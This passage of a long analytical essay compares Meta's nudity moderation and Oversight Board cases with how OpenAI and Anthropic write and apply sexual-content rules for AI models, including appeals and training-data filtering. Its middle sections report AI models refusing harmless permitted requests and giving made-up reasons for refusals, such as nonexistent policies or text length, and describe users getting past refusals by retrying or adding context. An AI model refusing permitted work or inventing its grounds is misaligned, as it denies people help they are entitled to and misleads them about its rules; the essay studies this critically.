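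Majumdar and colleagues paid between $26 and $49 to run Gemini 3.5 over all 4,000 posts, with longer instructions costing more. At the higher price, a little over one cent per post, Instagram could have checked all 1.7 million of its EU nudity removals from the first half of 2025 for about $21,000. Meta's policies are almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, but even at nine times the price, those checks would have cost less than $200,000. Checking every upload would cost far more, but a platform only has to check pictures it is about to remove.

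Speed isn't an obvious obstacle either. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact model that judged a picture and its text together in 76 milliseconds. But small specialist models may be worse at following a particular platform's exceptions. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, did much worse than the general model it was based on, and giving it Bluesky's full policy didn't close the gap.

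The remaining errors depend more on the standard Meta sets for its software. In its 2021 reply to the Board, Meta said that it typically launched automated removal only when it was at least as accurate as reviewers, and in 2026 it promised to use new models only where they consistently beat its existing methods. These requirements are sensible for the average picture, but exceptions are so rare that they barely affect overall accuracy. In the hypothetical above, a program that removed every flagged image would be 97% accurate. It would beat a reviewer who recognised every breastfeeding photograph but let through 4% of the pornography. Meta could also require a minimum accuracy on permitted nudes, which such a program would fail to meet.

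Human review was Meta's remedy for the breast cancer posts, and Meta also chooses how to organise it. It classes nudity as "language agnostic" and sends it to a worldwide pool of about 4,600 reviewers, because such content "generally does not contain language". This is efficient for pornography, but the Brazilian user had explained the picture in a Portuguese title printed across the top. A reviewer who couldn't read Portuguese would have had to decide from eight photographs of breasts.

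## Who can obtain an exception

Even a reviewer who fully understands a photograph must remove it if it breaks the written rule and no exception covers it, unless Meta's policy staff grant an allowance. Whether the policy staff see the photograph depends a good deal on who posted it.

### Meta's two allowances

The newsworthiness allowance, which grew out of the dispute over the napalm photograph, requires staff to weigh the public interest in a post against the risk of harm. They ask whether the post reveals an imminent threat to health or safety, or expresses views under debate in a political process. They also consider conditions in the country, such as whether it is at war or has a free press. An allowance can be "narrow", covering one post, or "scaled", covering, for example, every use of a phrase.

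Axios' *Facebook to label newsworthy posts that otherwise break its rules* (2020) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that the company made such exceptions "a handful of times a year". Meta documented 68 in the year to June 2022. The count has since fallen, but the share that went to politicians rose from 19% that year to 45% in the year to June 2025. Meta says it doesn't presume that anything a politician posts is newsworthy. That may be true, since politicians post more of the political speech that the test favours. But they are also more likely to know someone at Meta, and the company doesn't publish how many posts it turned down.

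Meta can also grant a "spirit of the policy" allowance when following a rule literally would defeat its purpose, but it has published much less about this one. The Oversight Board asked for a public explanation with criteria, examples and counts, and Meta agreed to provide at least some of this. In March 2026, Meta was "still considering ways" to add the details to its page on newsworthy content.

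Ordinary reviewers can't grant either allowance. According to Meta's page, reviewers consider several factors before escalating a potentially newsworthy post, but the Oversight Board found that the company doesn't instruct or empower them to look for posts that might qualify. A user who appeals may therefore just get another reviewer with the same limited powers.

Accounts in Meta's cross-check programme have a better chance of getting an exception. Their posts get extra review before Meta makes a final decision, and that review can put a post in front of staff who have the power to grant an allowance, a route other accounts lack. Meta describes the programme as a way to prevent mistakes, and there is a good case for it, since wrongly removing an opposition party's post during an election can do more damage than wrongly removing a holiday picture.

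The Board has asked Meta to publish its criteria for the list and to separate users who need protection for human rights reasons from those it includes for business reasons. In March 2026 Meta was still refining the criteria, but it had given regional staff a formal way to nominate accounts before important local events, which should help people unknown to staff at headquarters.

### Four posts of Indigenous women

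In June 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on four posts showing Indigenous women with bare breasts in non-sexual settings. All four broke the written rule, because Meta has no public exception for nudity that is customary among the people pictured.

| Post | Who posted it | Route to specialist staff | Meta's decision | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of two Himba women, July 2024 | Apparently a tourist | None at the time of removal | Removed | Restore |
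| Video of a Himba dance, July 2024 | A private user | None at the time of removal | Removed | Restore |
| Photograph of Yanomami women, March 2023 | A Brazilian political party | A personal contact at Meta | Removed, then restored as newsworthy | Leave up |
| Photograph of a Karo woman, May 2023 | A German newspaper | Cross-check | Left up under the spirit of the policy | Remove |

The Himba live in northern Namibia, where women may go bare-chested and wear symbolic jewellery. Software removed the photograph, and a reviewer rejected the user's appeal. The video stayed up after a classifier first flagged it, because Meta didn't prioritise it for review. As its audience grew, the classifier flagged it again, a reviewer removed it, and another reviewer rejected the appeal. Both captions named the Himba, which gave the reviewers a strong clue about what the posts showed, but neither post reached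 a specialist at that stage.

The Brazilian party's post praised government efforts against illegal mining on Yanomami land in the Amazon. The party's account was on the cross-check list, but the extra reviewer still removed the post. The party then contacted someone it knew at Meta, and policy experts restored the post. Cross-check worked better for the newspaper. After two reviewers decided that its photograph broke the rule, the programme sent it for another review, and Meta granted an allowance.

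Only posts from cross-checked accounts survived. Four cases can't show how large the advantage is, particularly as Meta picked two of them to refer to the Board. But Meta acknowledged that granting allowances only on escalation can lead to unequal enforcement.

Contacts inside a platform also help people who want content taken down. According to the digital rights organisation SMEX, a woman journalist targeted by an abusive account needed her connections at Meta to get the content reviewed. In its June 2026 decision on the AI-generated video, the Oversight Board proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report non-consensual images for them. That would produce more reports, but in that case Meta had failed to send the existing reports to a human reviewer.

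### How Meta and the Board judged consent

Meta has confidential guidelines for applying its "spirit of the policy" allowance to Indigenous nudity. Staff consider whether the nudity is part of a group's customs and socially acceptable there, using local knowledge from regional teams. They also check whether the picture could endanger the people in it.

In practice, Meta gave a lot of weight to who had posted the picture. It refused the allowance for both Himba posts because it saw no sign that the women had consented to their images being shared, and it thought the posters' reasons were mainly personal. It granted the allowance to the German newspaper because it assumed that a news outlet's photograph had been taken with consent and the understanding that it would be distributed. It saw no sign of likely consent in the Yanomami picture either, but decided that the public interest outweighed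 the risk.

The Oversight Board instead looked for signs of consent in the images. The two Himba women face the camera at close range, and the user had posted other photographs of themselves with the women. The dancers were performing in public for someone filming nearby. The Board also reasoned that Meta's guidelines allow custom to count as a sign of implicit consent where bare breasts are customary and not sexual.

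The Board's approach is better than Meta's, because a woman's behaviour in a photograph is stronger evidence of her wishes than the identity of its publisher. But it's still weak evidence, because a woman who faces a tourist's camera may know about the photograph without agreeing to its appearing on Instagram. The Board conceded that consent to being photographed can differ from consent to publication.

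The Board split over the German newspaper. The article described an American journalist's visit to a Mayan village in Mexico and what she learned there about raising children. The photograph, apparently from an agency, seems to show a Karo woman from Ethiopia. Going bare-chested is customary among the Karo but not among the Maya.

The majority held that Meta should have removed the picture. It reasoned that publication by a news outlet didn't establish whether the woman had consented, and that the outlet had probably known she wasn't Mayan. The picture also failed Meta's own test, because the article had nothing to do with a tradition of nudity. The majority thought that using her picture to illustrate someone else's culture harmed her privacy and dignity, and it worried about publishers using nudity as clickbait.

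The minority presumed consent because nudity is customary among the Karo and they have often agreed to be photographed. It saw no evidence of bad motives and thought the newspaper had relied on the agency in good faith. The picture shows no Mayan people, so their privacy was not at stake. The minority would have treated the post as newsworthy despite the mix-up.

The minority is right that the mismatch tells us almost nothing about whether the woman agreed to pose. The majority's better argument is about misrepresentation. Even if she was happy to be photographed as a Karo woman, she probably never agreed to represent Mayan mothers in a German newspaper. Specialist review didn't prevent this error. Meta's experts had confirmed that the nudity was customary for an Indigenous group, but the article was about a different group.

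### The exception the Board recommended

In its one formal recommendation, the Board asked Meta to publish an exception for bare-chested Indigenous women where the nudity reflects accepted custom and belief and the post doesn't misrepresent them. Only specialist staff would apply the exception, and only to posts escalated to them.

Meta told the Board that its current enforcement technology made any new exception to the nudity rule difficult to implement. The Board replied that Meta already has to distinguish nudity in protests from other nudity. An escalation-only exception also avoids most of the problem, because neither the software nor ordinary reviewers would have to apply it. The same policy already includes a similar exception for satirical nudity, which Meta says it may allow "in certain cases", under a heading for rules that need additional information or context to enforce. So technology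 is a weak reason to keep the Indigenous exception off the public page.

More seriously, publishing the exception wouldn't make it easier to obtain. A Himba user could read it, quote it in an appeal and still get a reviewer who can't apply it. The Board has doubted in earlier cases that escalation-only rules are effective, but considered a clearly defined exception better than an allowance with confidential criteria.

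In its reasoning, the Board suggested that ordinary reviewers could recognise posts to escalate by looking for relevant hashtags or location tags, or for body paint, jewellery, feathers and ceremonial objects. This would probably have worked for both Himba posts. Pornographers would gain little by copying the hashtags, just as they would gain little by using the words "breast cancer".

The visual cues are proxies, though, and they favour ceremony over ordinary life. A woman in body paint at a festival would be easy to recognise as an exception, but the same woman cooking dinner without jewellery might not be, even though her picture would be just as innocent.

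The Board also suggested special appeal routes for Indigenous communities, whose members could ask Meta to restore pictures it had wrongly removed or to take down pictures shared without consent. But none of these suggestions is part of the formal recommendation, which the Board will count as implemented once Meta updates its public policy. Meta could therefore meet the recommendation without making it easier for a Himba user to reach a specialist.

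Meta promised to carry out the rulings on the four posts within seven days. In *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025), Meta classified the recommendation as "Assessing Feasibility" and said it would explore adding more detail about the allowance. In a March 2026 update, it wrote only that the work "remains in progress". The public policy still had no such exception in late November 2026, almost a year and a half after the decision.

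### When an allowance should become a written rule

The Oversight Board also said that when a company repeatedly uses an allowance in the same way, it should carefully assess whether to write that allowance into its policy. Customary nudity is an obvious candidate, since Meta told the Board that such cases are repeatedly escalated. The Board mentioned the Reed Dance in Eswatini, where some women are bare-chested, as another tradition that the current rule keeps off the platform.

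Basing exceptions on repeated allowances would be better than waiting for protests. Nursing mothers needed years of campaigning to change Facebook's rule, while Meta could find a repeated allowance in its own records. Outsiders can't check those records, however, because in March 2026 Meta still hadn't published the counts the Board had requested.

Even complete figures on allowances would miss people whose cases never reached a specialist. If political parties obtained 20 allowances for pictures of Indigenous women and private users obtained none because reviewers rejected all their appeals, Meta would see in its records a need for an exception covering political posts. To find needs beyond political posts, Meta would also have to count rejected appeals that mention custom or culture.

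### Asking an AI model again

Users of AI products can try again without a contact at the company. If ChatGPT refuses to draw a breast examination for the nursing student, she can explain that it's for a course, ask for a diagram instead, or send the same request again.

Researchers who study automated decisions would call the student's rewording of her request a form of recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) gives the example of someone who pays off outstanding loans to reverse an unfavourable decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse from contestability, which it defines as giving people information they can use to demand that a past decision be revoked. The student works around the refusal without challenging it, so nobody at OpenAI has to decide whether it was wrong, and the next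 student may get the same refusal.

Still, users can often get past a refusal. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reported several refusals of harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four prompts after they were wrongly classed as "violative cyber content". Some refusals across the models disappeared when the testers tried again, and others disappeared only after the testers stated that the content was fictitious. None of these examples involved nudity, but a student who adds "for a nursing course" to a request is similarly giving the model context.

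Each further review of a permitted post increases the risk that a platform will wrongly remove it, but each further attempt with a generator gives the user another chance to succeed. In a hypothetical case where a generator wrongly refuses a permitted picture 30% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that four attempts all fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%.

Retrying also helps users with bad intentions. If the same generator blocks a forbidden picture 95% of the time, four attempts give a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, chance of getting it. Before making retries more successful, a company needs to consider what else they would let through. If an output filter blocks every visible nipple, neither retrying nor explaining will help the student.

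Rewording also works best for people who can guess what went wrong, and the model's own explanation may mislead them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten commercial models from five companies with requests for political criticism. Some models refused to write flyers against leaders such as Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, citing a general policy against criticising named leaders that, as far as the Board could tell, didn't exist. The same models then wrote flyers against Donald Trump or King Charles.

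*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models to repeat texts. In some refusals, the stated reason was the text's length. When the researchers cut those texts to 19,000 characters, some requests went through, but others were refused again for the same stated reason. A user who believed that explanation could waste a lot of time shortening the text.

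The Board recommended that AI companies tell users clearly and specifically when company policy or a legal restriction leads to a refusal. This would help users only if the explanation came from a record of which check blocked the request, rather than from the model generating a plausible reason.

### Feedback and appeals at AI companies

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a practical test for decisions that rely on AI. People affected by a decision should be able to see how to challenge it, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense under the published rules. Meta's appeals meet part of this test, but refusals by AI models mostly fail it because the main companies seem to have no public procedure for asking a person to reconsider a single refused request.

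*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the moderation policies of 14 generative AI tools. The policies covered moderation practices thoroughly but weren't specific about how users could appeal. OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted appeals from people whose accounts they suspended, but that doesn't help a user who still has an account but was refused an image.

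Chatbots commonly have a thumbs-down button for sending feedback, with no guarantee of a reply. In *Restrictions in AI Content Generation*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that OpenAI had removed the button for disagreeing with policy refusals and that no staff member had joined the discussion. This is one customer's account, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI offers other customers.

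Some people complain in app stores instead. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found that 55% of reviews discussing content policies expressed dissatisfaction and 28% were positive. The most common complaint was that the app had blocked harmless prompts, at 29%, compared with 6% for moderation that let too much through. People who write reviews aren't typical users, and someone who asked for pornography may call the request harmless. But a developer looking for over-refusals could start by reading these complaints.

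Outside researchers have little information for comparing companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. One indicator covers whether a developer discloses a way to submit feedback and summarises what users say. Others cover how, and how often, it enforces its usage policy. No indicator's title mentions appeals against refusals.

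People who post AI pictures on a platform can use its ordinary appeals process. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) examined 40 platforms and found that they generally apply the same process to AI content as to everything else, although only Reddit and X mentioned appeals when discussing moderation of AI content. The Oversight Board is less help to people using Meta's AI models, because its charter covers posts that Meta has removed or left up. A user whose request a model refuses has no obvious way to bring a case.

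The closest thing to cross-check in AI products is the wider permission that companies give to developers and business customers. A medical publisher that builds its own teaching tool can change some defaults that the nursing student has to accept in ChatGPT. This is much more open than cross-check because the options are publicly documented and customers don't need a contact at the company. But it favours people with money and technical skill, and a student who needs one picture is unlikely to build an application to get it. The customer who reported a blocked image on OpenAI's forum also found that developer access doesn't always bring more freedom.

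AI companies have little reason to have a person review every refusal, since many users can get what they want by asking again. An appeal would be most useful to a student who rewords a request and finds that every version fails, because a fixed filter has probably blocked them all. A company could limit human review to these repeated failures and correct the filter when the student is right, which would also help everyone else who asks for the same picture.

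## How AI companies write sexual-content rules for their models

The nursing student could show that ChatGPT was wrong to refuse her picture only if a rule permitted it. OpenAI's rules on sexual content are in two documents that differ, one for users and one for models.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, govern how people may use its products. They forbid "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", sexualising anyone under 18, and exposing minors to sexual material, but they contain no general ban on sexual content involving adults.

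The Model Spec, which governs what the models produce, is stricter. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models not to generate erotica, extreme gore, or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in "scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate".

An adult who asks ChatGPT for a pornographic story doesn't break OpenAI's usage policies, but the model should still decline under the Model Spec, which covers its output. Users have noticed the mismatch, and one thread on OpenAI's developer forum is titled *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*. Someone who had read only the usage policies could easily mistake the refusal for over-refusal.

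### A ban on erotica

Meta's rule starts from body parts and then lists exceptions, while OpenAI's bans erotica and doesn't mention nudity. Under OpenAI's rule, a picture of a nursing mother shouldn't need an exception, because it isn't erotica on any ordinary reading. The same is true of a topless photograph from a family beach holiday, which Meta removes.

This works only if people agree on what erotica is, and the rule doesn't define it. A user in the same forum thread asked what counts as erotica in ChatGPT. The closest answer is two examples in the Model Spec. In one, a user requests a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the model should write it without explicit detail. In the other, a user asks bluntly what happens during intercourse, and the model should explain the biology. OpenAI lists a refusal to "help with generating erotic content" as a violation in that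 second case, so over-refusal also breaches the Spec.

Both examples are about text, though the rule applies equally to text, audio and images. A writer can leave out explicit detail by ending the scene early, but a picture of the same couple has to show or hide particular parts of their bodies, and the Spec has no example of how much a picture may show. Whoever builds the image filter needs something a classifier can score, and a visible nipple is an obvious candidate. The filter could then reintroduce the proxy that OpenAI left out of its written rule.

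### Who can change the rule

The Model Spec gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule in a conversation. Only OpenAI can override a "system" rule, for example in one product or for one age group. Developers or users can change the defaults, which rank below both.

The erotica rule is at the system level, so the medical publisher building a teaching tool can't switch it off. The publisher can tell the model that its users are nurses, which is evidence that the context is medical. The student can do the same in her own message, though her claim is weaker evidence.

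Users have more freedom with material they supply. A novelist who has written a sex scene can ask the model to translate it, summarise it or correct the grammar, but the model shouldn't add anything explicit. OpenAI reasons that transforming text the user already has adds little risk. It also mentions content moderation as a legitimate use, which would be difficult with a model that refused to classify pornography.

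The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) added that the policies on sensitive content have no "good cause" exception, even for seemingly legitimate research. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that allows erotica in scientific contexts. OpenAI may have meant that a good reason doesn't justify producing forbidden material, and that erotica in a scientific context isn't forbidden, but few readers would work that out from the text.

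Context makes no difference when the content sexualises minors. In another of the Spec's examples, a user requests a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher. The model should refuse, though it can offer a story without sexual detail about the psychological and legal consequences.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prohibited pornography and "erotic chats" in an older version of its usage policy. It also banned content "meant for sexual gratification", including descriptions of sexual intercourse, sexual acts or fetishes.

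The words about gratification make the rule depend on the content's purpose, as YouTube's policy does, but the list that follows nearly undoes this. Biology lessons and many novels describe sexual intercourse, yet the clause had no exception for education or art. A sensible reader would take the list as examples of content meant to arouse, but a literal reader could conclude that Claude should refuse the question about intercourse that OpenAI requires its models to answer.

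Anthropic's rule on minors is clearer. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in an archive of company policies, records a ban on sexualising them "including in fictional settings or via roleplay". The ban covers anyone under 18, regardless of local law. According to ConductAtlas, the version in force since 12 November 2026 has three tiers of restrictions, and the top tier consists of absolute prohibitions for all users.

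Both companies can make special arrangements for particular customers. These resemble Meta's allowances, except that they cover a customer's use of the product instead of a single post. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows contracts that adapt its restrictions for certain governments if the company judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to approved partners after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. OpenAI's only example concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and neither company's arrangement appears designed for customers such as nursing schools.

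### How OpenAI revised its rule

OpenAI's Model Spec, introduced in May 2024, included a rule against responding with "not safe for work" content. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the definition as anything inappropriate "in a conversation in a professional setting", with erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity as examples.

This standard was loose, much like "remove indecent pictures", because workplaces differ in what people can properly discuss. A breast examination is a normal subject in a clinic but not in a bank. The definition also put a swear word in the same category as pornography.

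OpenAI added that it was exploring whether to allow such content in "age-appropriate contexts". After some commentators took this as a plan for AI pornography, a spokesperson told Quartz that the company did not intend to create any.

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced the rule with one that covered only sexual content and gore, with exceptions for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". A separate ban on hateful content covered slurs. By October, OpenAI treated swearing only as a matter of style, and a user could get the model to swear just by asking it to talk like a realistic pirate.

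OpenAI wrote in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that the "Stay in bounds" chapter of the February revision was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. This should help people who complain about refusals. If nothing in that chapter justifies refusing the student's request, then by OpenAI's own account the model made a mistake.

That September, OpenAI also renamed its highest level of authority from "platform" to "root" and placed it above "system", according to its *Model Release Notes*. The two levels had previously been equal. By October, the rules on hateful content and violent extremism were at root, while the erotica rule, which had been at the same level as them, was at system. OpenAI uses the system level for rules that may vary by product or by the user's age.

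OpenAI could now give adults erotica while keeping its rule against it for other users. It announced a plan to do this in October 2025, which drew a backlash (Fortune, 2025). By March 2026 it had retreated from the plan, according to Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026).

The train example also changed. In the February version, the model could either refuse outright or write a toned-down story without mentioning that it had left anything out. In the October version, the acceptable answer first tells the user that the model can't create sexually explicit content and then gives the milder story. This is better for the user, who gets a story and learns where the limit is.

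Between February and October 2025, OpenAI changed "creative" to "artistic" in its list of exceptions. The release notes for September and October don't mention the change, but it can be found by comparing the two published versions. The notes for December 2025 and August 2026 don't mention any change to the erotica rule either. The rule has probably stayed much the same, but the notes aren't strong evidence of that because they also left out the change to "artistic".

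OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which bar sexualised immersive roleplay with them.

### Asking a thousand people

Facebook added its exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy after protests from people whose photographs it had removed. OpenAI tried asking the public before there was a protest. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a set of prompts. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

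The participants and the model agreed about 80% of the time but tended to differ on sexual or graphic content, among other areas. According to LLMBase, participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and OpenAI deferred the change until it had done more research and product development.

OpenAI had fair reasons to be cautious. The participants compared answers without weighing trade-offs between principles, so someone who liked an erotic story may not have thought about how to keep it from children or whether some users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The comparison also depended on how a model interpreted the Spec, which OpenAI calls "inherently underspecified".

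A survey like this can show what most people want, but it is a poor way to find the kind of errors that led Facebook to make exceptions. Few of the 1,000 participants would have had a mastectomy, and probably fewer had tried to make a picture of one. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants could only react to problems it had already thought of. Barrington petitioned Facebook about a problem that a general survey would probably have missed.

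### Platform exceptions beside OpenAI's contexts

The Model Spec has two lists of contexts in which sensitive content is acceptable. The introduction to the relevant chapter mentions educational, medical and historical contexts, while the erotica rule mentions scientific, historical, news and artistic ones. Neither list is meant to be complete.

| Subject | Meta's rule for photographs | OpenAI's Model Spec |
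|---|---|---|
| Breastfeeding | Named; visible to everyone | Left to judgement, though it isn't erotica on an ordinary reading |
| Mastectomy | Named; behind a label | Not named, but "medical" contexts are |
| Self-examination | Named for genitals; nipples come under medical or health contexts; behind a label | Not named, but "medical" contexts are |
| Art | Named for physical art; nudes that are the focus of the image are limited to adults, behind a label | "Artistic" contexts named, in any medium |
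| Protest | Named for female nipples | Left to judgement; "news" or "historical" may fit |
| Indigenous custom | No public exception; specialists may grant an allowance | Left to judgement, though it isn't erotica on an ordinary reading |

OpenAI's rule names one of the six subjects directly and covers two more with a broader word. It has fewer exceptions than Meta's rule because it bans less, and on paper it permits more of these pictures.

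The Himba dance is the clearest example. Meta could have kept the video up only by granting an allowance. Under OpenAI's rule for its models, the only test is whether a picture of the dance is erotic, and it plainly isn't.

Art is the one subject where OpenAI's wording is much broader than Meta's. OpenAI permits "artistic" contexts in any medium and does not define the term.

### Principles and lists

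General principles cover cases nobody foresaw. Facebook, for example, had to decide whether to allow images of a baby asleep after a feed, a mother using a supplementer and a girl nursing a goat. None is erotica, so a principle against erotica would have allowed all three without an amendment.

These are easy cases, chosen with hindsight, but the principle also works well on some harder ones. Pornography that imitates breastfeeding is still erotica, and so are shots of breasts that someone cuts from a cancer documentary and reposts to arouse viewers. Facebook handled the imitations more clumsily, by limiting its breastfeeding exception to infants.

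Facebook used lists mainly to keep thousands of reviewers consistent. That reason also applies less to AI, because a company can train one model to apply its principle to everybody. However, the next section shows that models don't always follow their rules.

OpenAI still defends detailed rules. In its March 2026 explanation, it argued that a model has access only to the conversation, which rarely reveals the user's full situation or what will happen to the output. A moderator looking at an unexplained photograph has much the same problem. Specific guidance makes the model treat similar requests alike even without that information.

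OpenAI's better argument is that greater intelligence doesn't settle questions of value. Even if a model understood perfectly what a picture shows, someone would still have to decide whether adults should be able to have it. The company wrote that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

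Written lists also let outsiders prove that a company made a mistake. Barrington could quote what Facebook had written about breastfeeding and ask why cancer was different. The Oversight Board could show that the Brazilian user's post should have stayed up, because the exception for breast cancer awareness was already in writing. Sex educators on TikTok could cite an exception for videos with an educational purpose, but whether a video has one is a matter of opinion, so TikTok could disagree.

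Users of AI models are closer to the educators' position. Suppose ChatGPT refuses to draw a crowd of bare-chested women at a protest. The text is vague enough that the user can say this is one of the "other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate" and OpenAI can say it isn't. The vagueness also makes over-refusals hard to count, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the rules permit the request.

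Lists also make changes easier to see. When Pinterest dropped its American exceptions for breastfeeding and mastectomy, a journalist could see that the sentences were gone. OpenAI says its own rules also constrain change by requiring it to be explicit, but this is true only of changes to the wording. OpenAI could become much stricter about which contexts are "appropriate" without editing the sentence.

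Lists worked badly for people the rule writers hadn't considered, such as the Himba women. A rule can also be precise but wrong, like Facebook's early requirement that a mother's areola stay covered. The platform evidence favors using a principle to decide what to permit and a list to hold the company to that decision.

OpenAI adds examples to the principles in its Model Spec. It compares the document to a constitution, which needs case law because its drafters can't foresee everything. By OpenAI's own test, two readers given a realistic request should be able to agree on whether an answer is clearly inside or outside the rules.

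The erotica rule passes this test for the question about intercourse but fails it for a nude in the style of Rubens, and probably for the protest. Two examples are too few for a rule that covers medicine, news, history and art in three media. OpenAI says it deliberately uses few examples and picks cases near a boundary, and platforms have spent more than a decade finding such cases. An example of a one-sided mastectomy with the other nipple visible would be far more informative to the model and the user than the word "medical". If another example covered a picture of a woman examining her breast, the nursing student could quote it.

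Meta has objected that publishing too many examples helps people evade its rules. The objection is reasonable for solicitation, where people can adjust their wording to stay just within the rules. It is weak for medical examples, because someone who copies the permitted request will get a clinical picture of a breast examination, which the rules already allow.

### When every story is creative

An example for art would be much harder to write. Read literally, the exception for "creative" contexts in the February 2025 version covered almost all written erotica, since every erotic story is creative writing. OpenAI clearly didn't intend this, because its own example of the exception barred explicit detail from the story about the train, which is as creative as any other short story.

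Changing "creative" to "artistic" helps a little because it suggests that a story needs some merit or serious aim beyond being made up. But the model then has to judge literature. In an exchange that a reader posted on the blog thezvi, ChatGPT called the boundary subjective and agreed that if a gallery can show Jeff Koons's pornographic series *Made in Heaven*, it's hard to explain why writing that only titillates can't be art. Chatbots agree too readily for this concession to count for much, but the argument is sound.

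Medical purposes are easier to handle than fictional ones because they limit what the output needs to contain. A picture for a lesson on breast examination needs a breast, a hand in the right position and perhaps some arrows. If the user also requests lingerie and a seductive expression, the model can leave them out or ask the user why they are needed. In an erotic novel, the explicit scene may be what the author wants to write, so the stated purpose doesn't help the model identify unnecessary content. The model can only decide whether to accept the user's claim to be writing a novel, which anyone can make.

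YouTube faces the same difficulty and considers whether a video's primary purpose is artistic and whether its sexual content is gratuitous. Both tests require judgement, but YouTube can apply them to a finished video, whereas for a model asked to write the first page of a novel, they must be applied without the rest of the book.

Anthropic's older policy had no art exception in its clause on sexual content. That made the clause easier to apply, but enforcing it literally would have ruled out a great deal of ordinary fiction.

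Both companies also set some limits that apply regardless of artistic purpose. They ban sexual content about minors even in fiction, and OpenAI forbids non-consensual intimate content (see the section on generated images). These limits depend on who appears in the work, so a model can apply them without judging the work's quality. Meta has moved toward this kind of rule with its exception for art depicting "non-real people".

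Once those limits are in place, it matters less whether a story about two invented adults is art, because no real person appears in it. The remaining risks are that children may read it or that someone may become dependent on the chatbot, and literary merit reduces neither. Checking the reader's age would address the first risk more directly than asking a model to tell literature from smut.

A broad artistic exception is riskier for images than for text, because a photorealistic nude of an invented adult may resemble a real person. OpenAI's rule nevertheless applies the same exception to both.

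## When models refuse or distort what their rules permit

OpenAI's rule allows a medical picture of a breast examination, but the nursing student may still not get one. The cause can be the company's selection of training data, the software that checks the prompt, the chat model's reply, or the program that checks the finished image. What she sees instead depends on the cause.

### Filtered training data

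An image generator learns from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. If its developer filters out most of the nude images, a student who asks for a nude figure that the rules permit may get a woman in a hospital gown, with no sign that anything went wrong.

In a 2022 post about DALL·E 2, OpenAI described how it built such a filter. Staff described the sexual and violent images they wanted to remove, collected a few hundred examples, trained classifiers, and improved them by labelling difficult pictures. They set the threshold to catch nearly everything, accepting many false positives, because a company can train a model on more data later but can't easily remove what it has already learned. Filtering removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures broke no rule.

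To check that the filters worked, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, one on all the data and one on the filtered data. The second generally produced less explicit and graphic content when asked for it, but it also had an unexpected bias. Given the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. OpenAI counted words in the captions and found that the filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. It suspected that the dataset showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might also be biased.

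OpenAI solved this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. In its toy example, half the pictures show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two cats then remain for every dog, so counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, another classifier estimated how likely each picture was to come from the unfiltered set. A picture with a probability of 0.8 got a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With these weights, "woman" and "man" were both within about 1% of their original frequency.

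This worked for women in general because plenty of pictures of women passed the filter. Multiplying by four can't restore a subject if the filter removed every picture of it, for example every photograph of a one-sided mastectomy.

Stability AI had a similar problem with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image model it released in November 2022 after filtering adult content out of the training data. Fortune (2022) reported that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, told users it had to prevent either pictures of children or pornographic pictures, because allowing both was too dangerous. Users accused the company of censorship. Stability AI admitted in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to draw. For version 2.1, released within weeks, the company trained the model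 further using a looser filter that still removed adult content but had fewer false positives. The company reported better anatomy and hands.

OpenAI also relaxed its broad filters for DALL·E 3 and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexualisation. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against drawing women. Early versions could still draw nudity, so OpenAI needed later checks to catch it.

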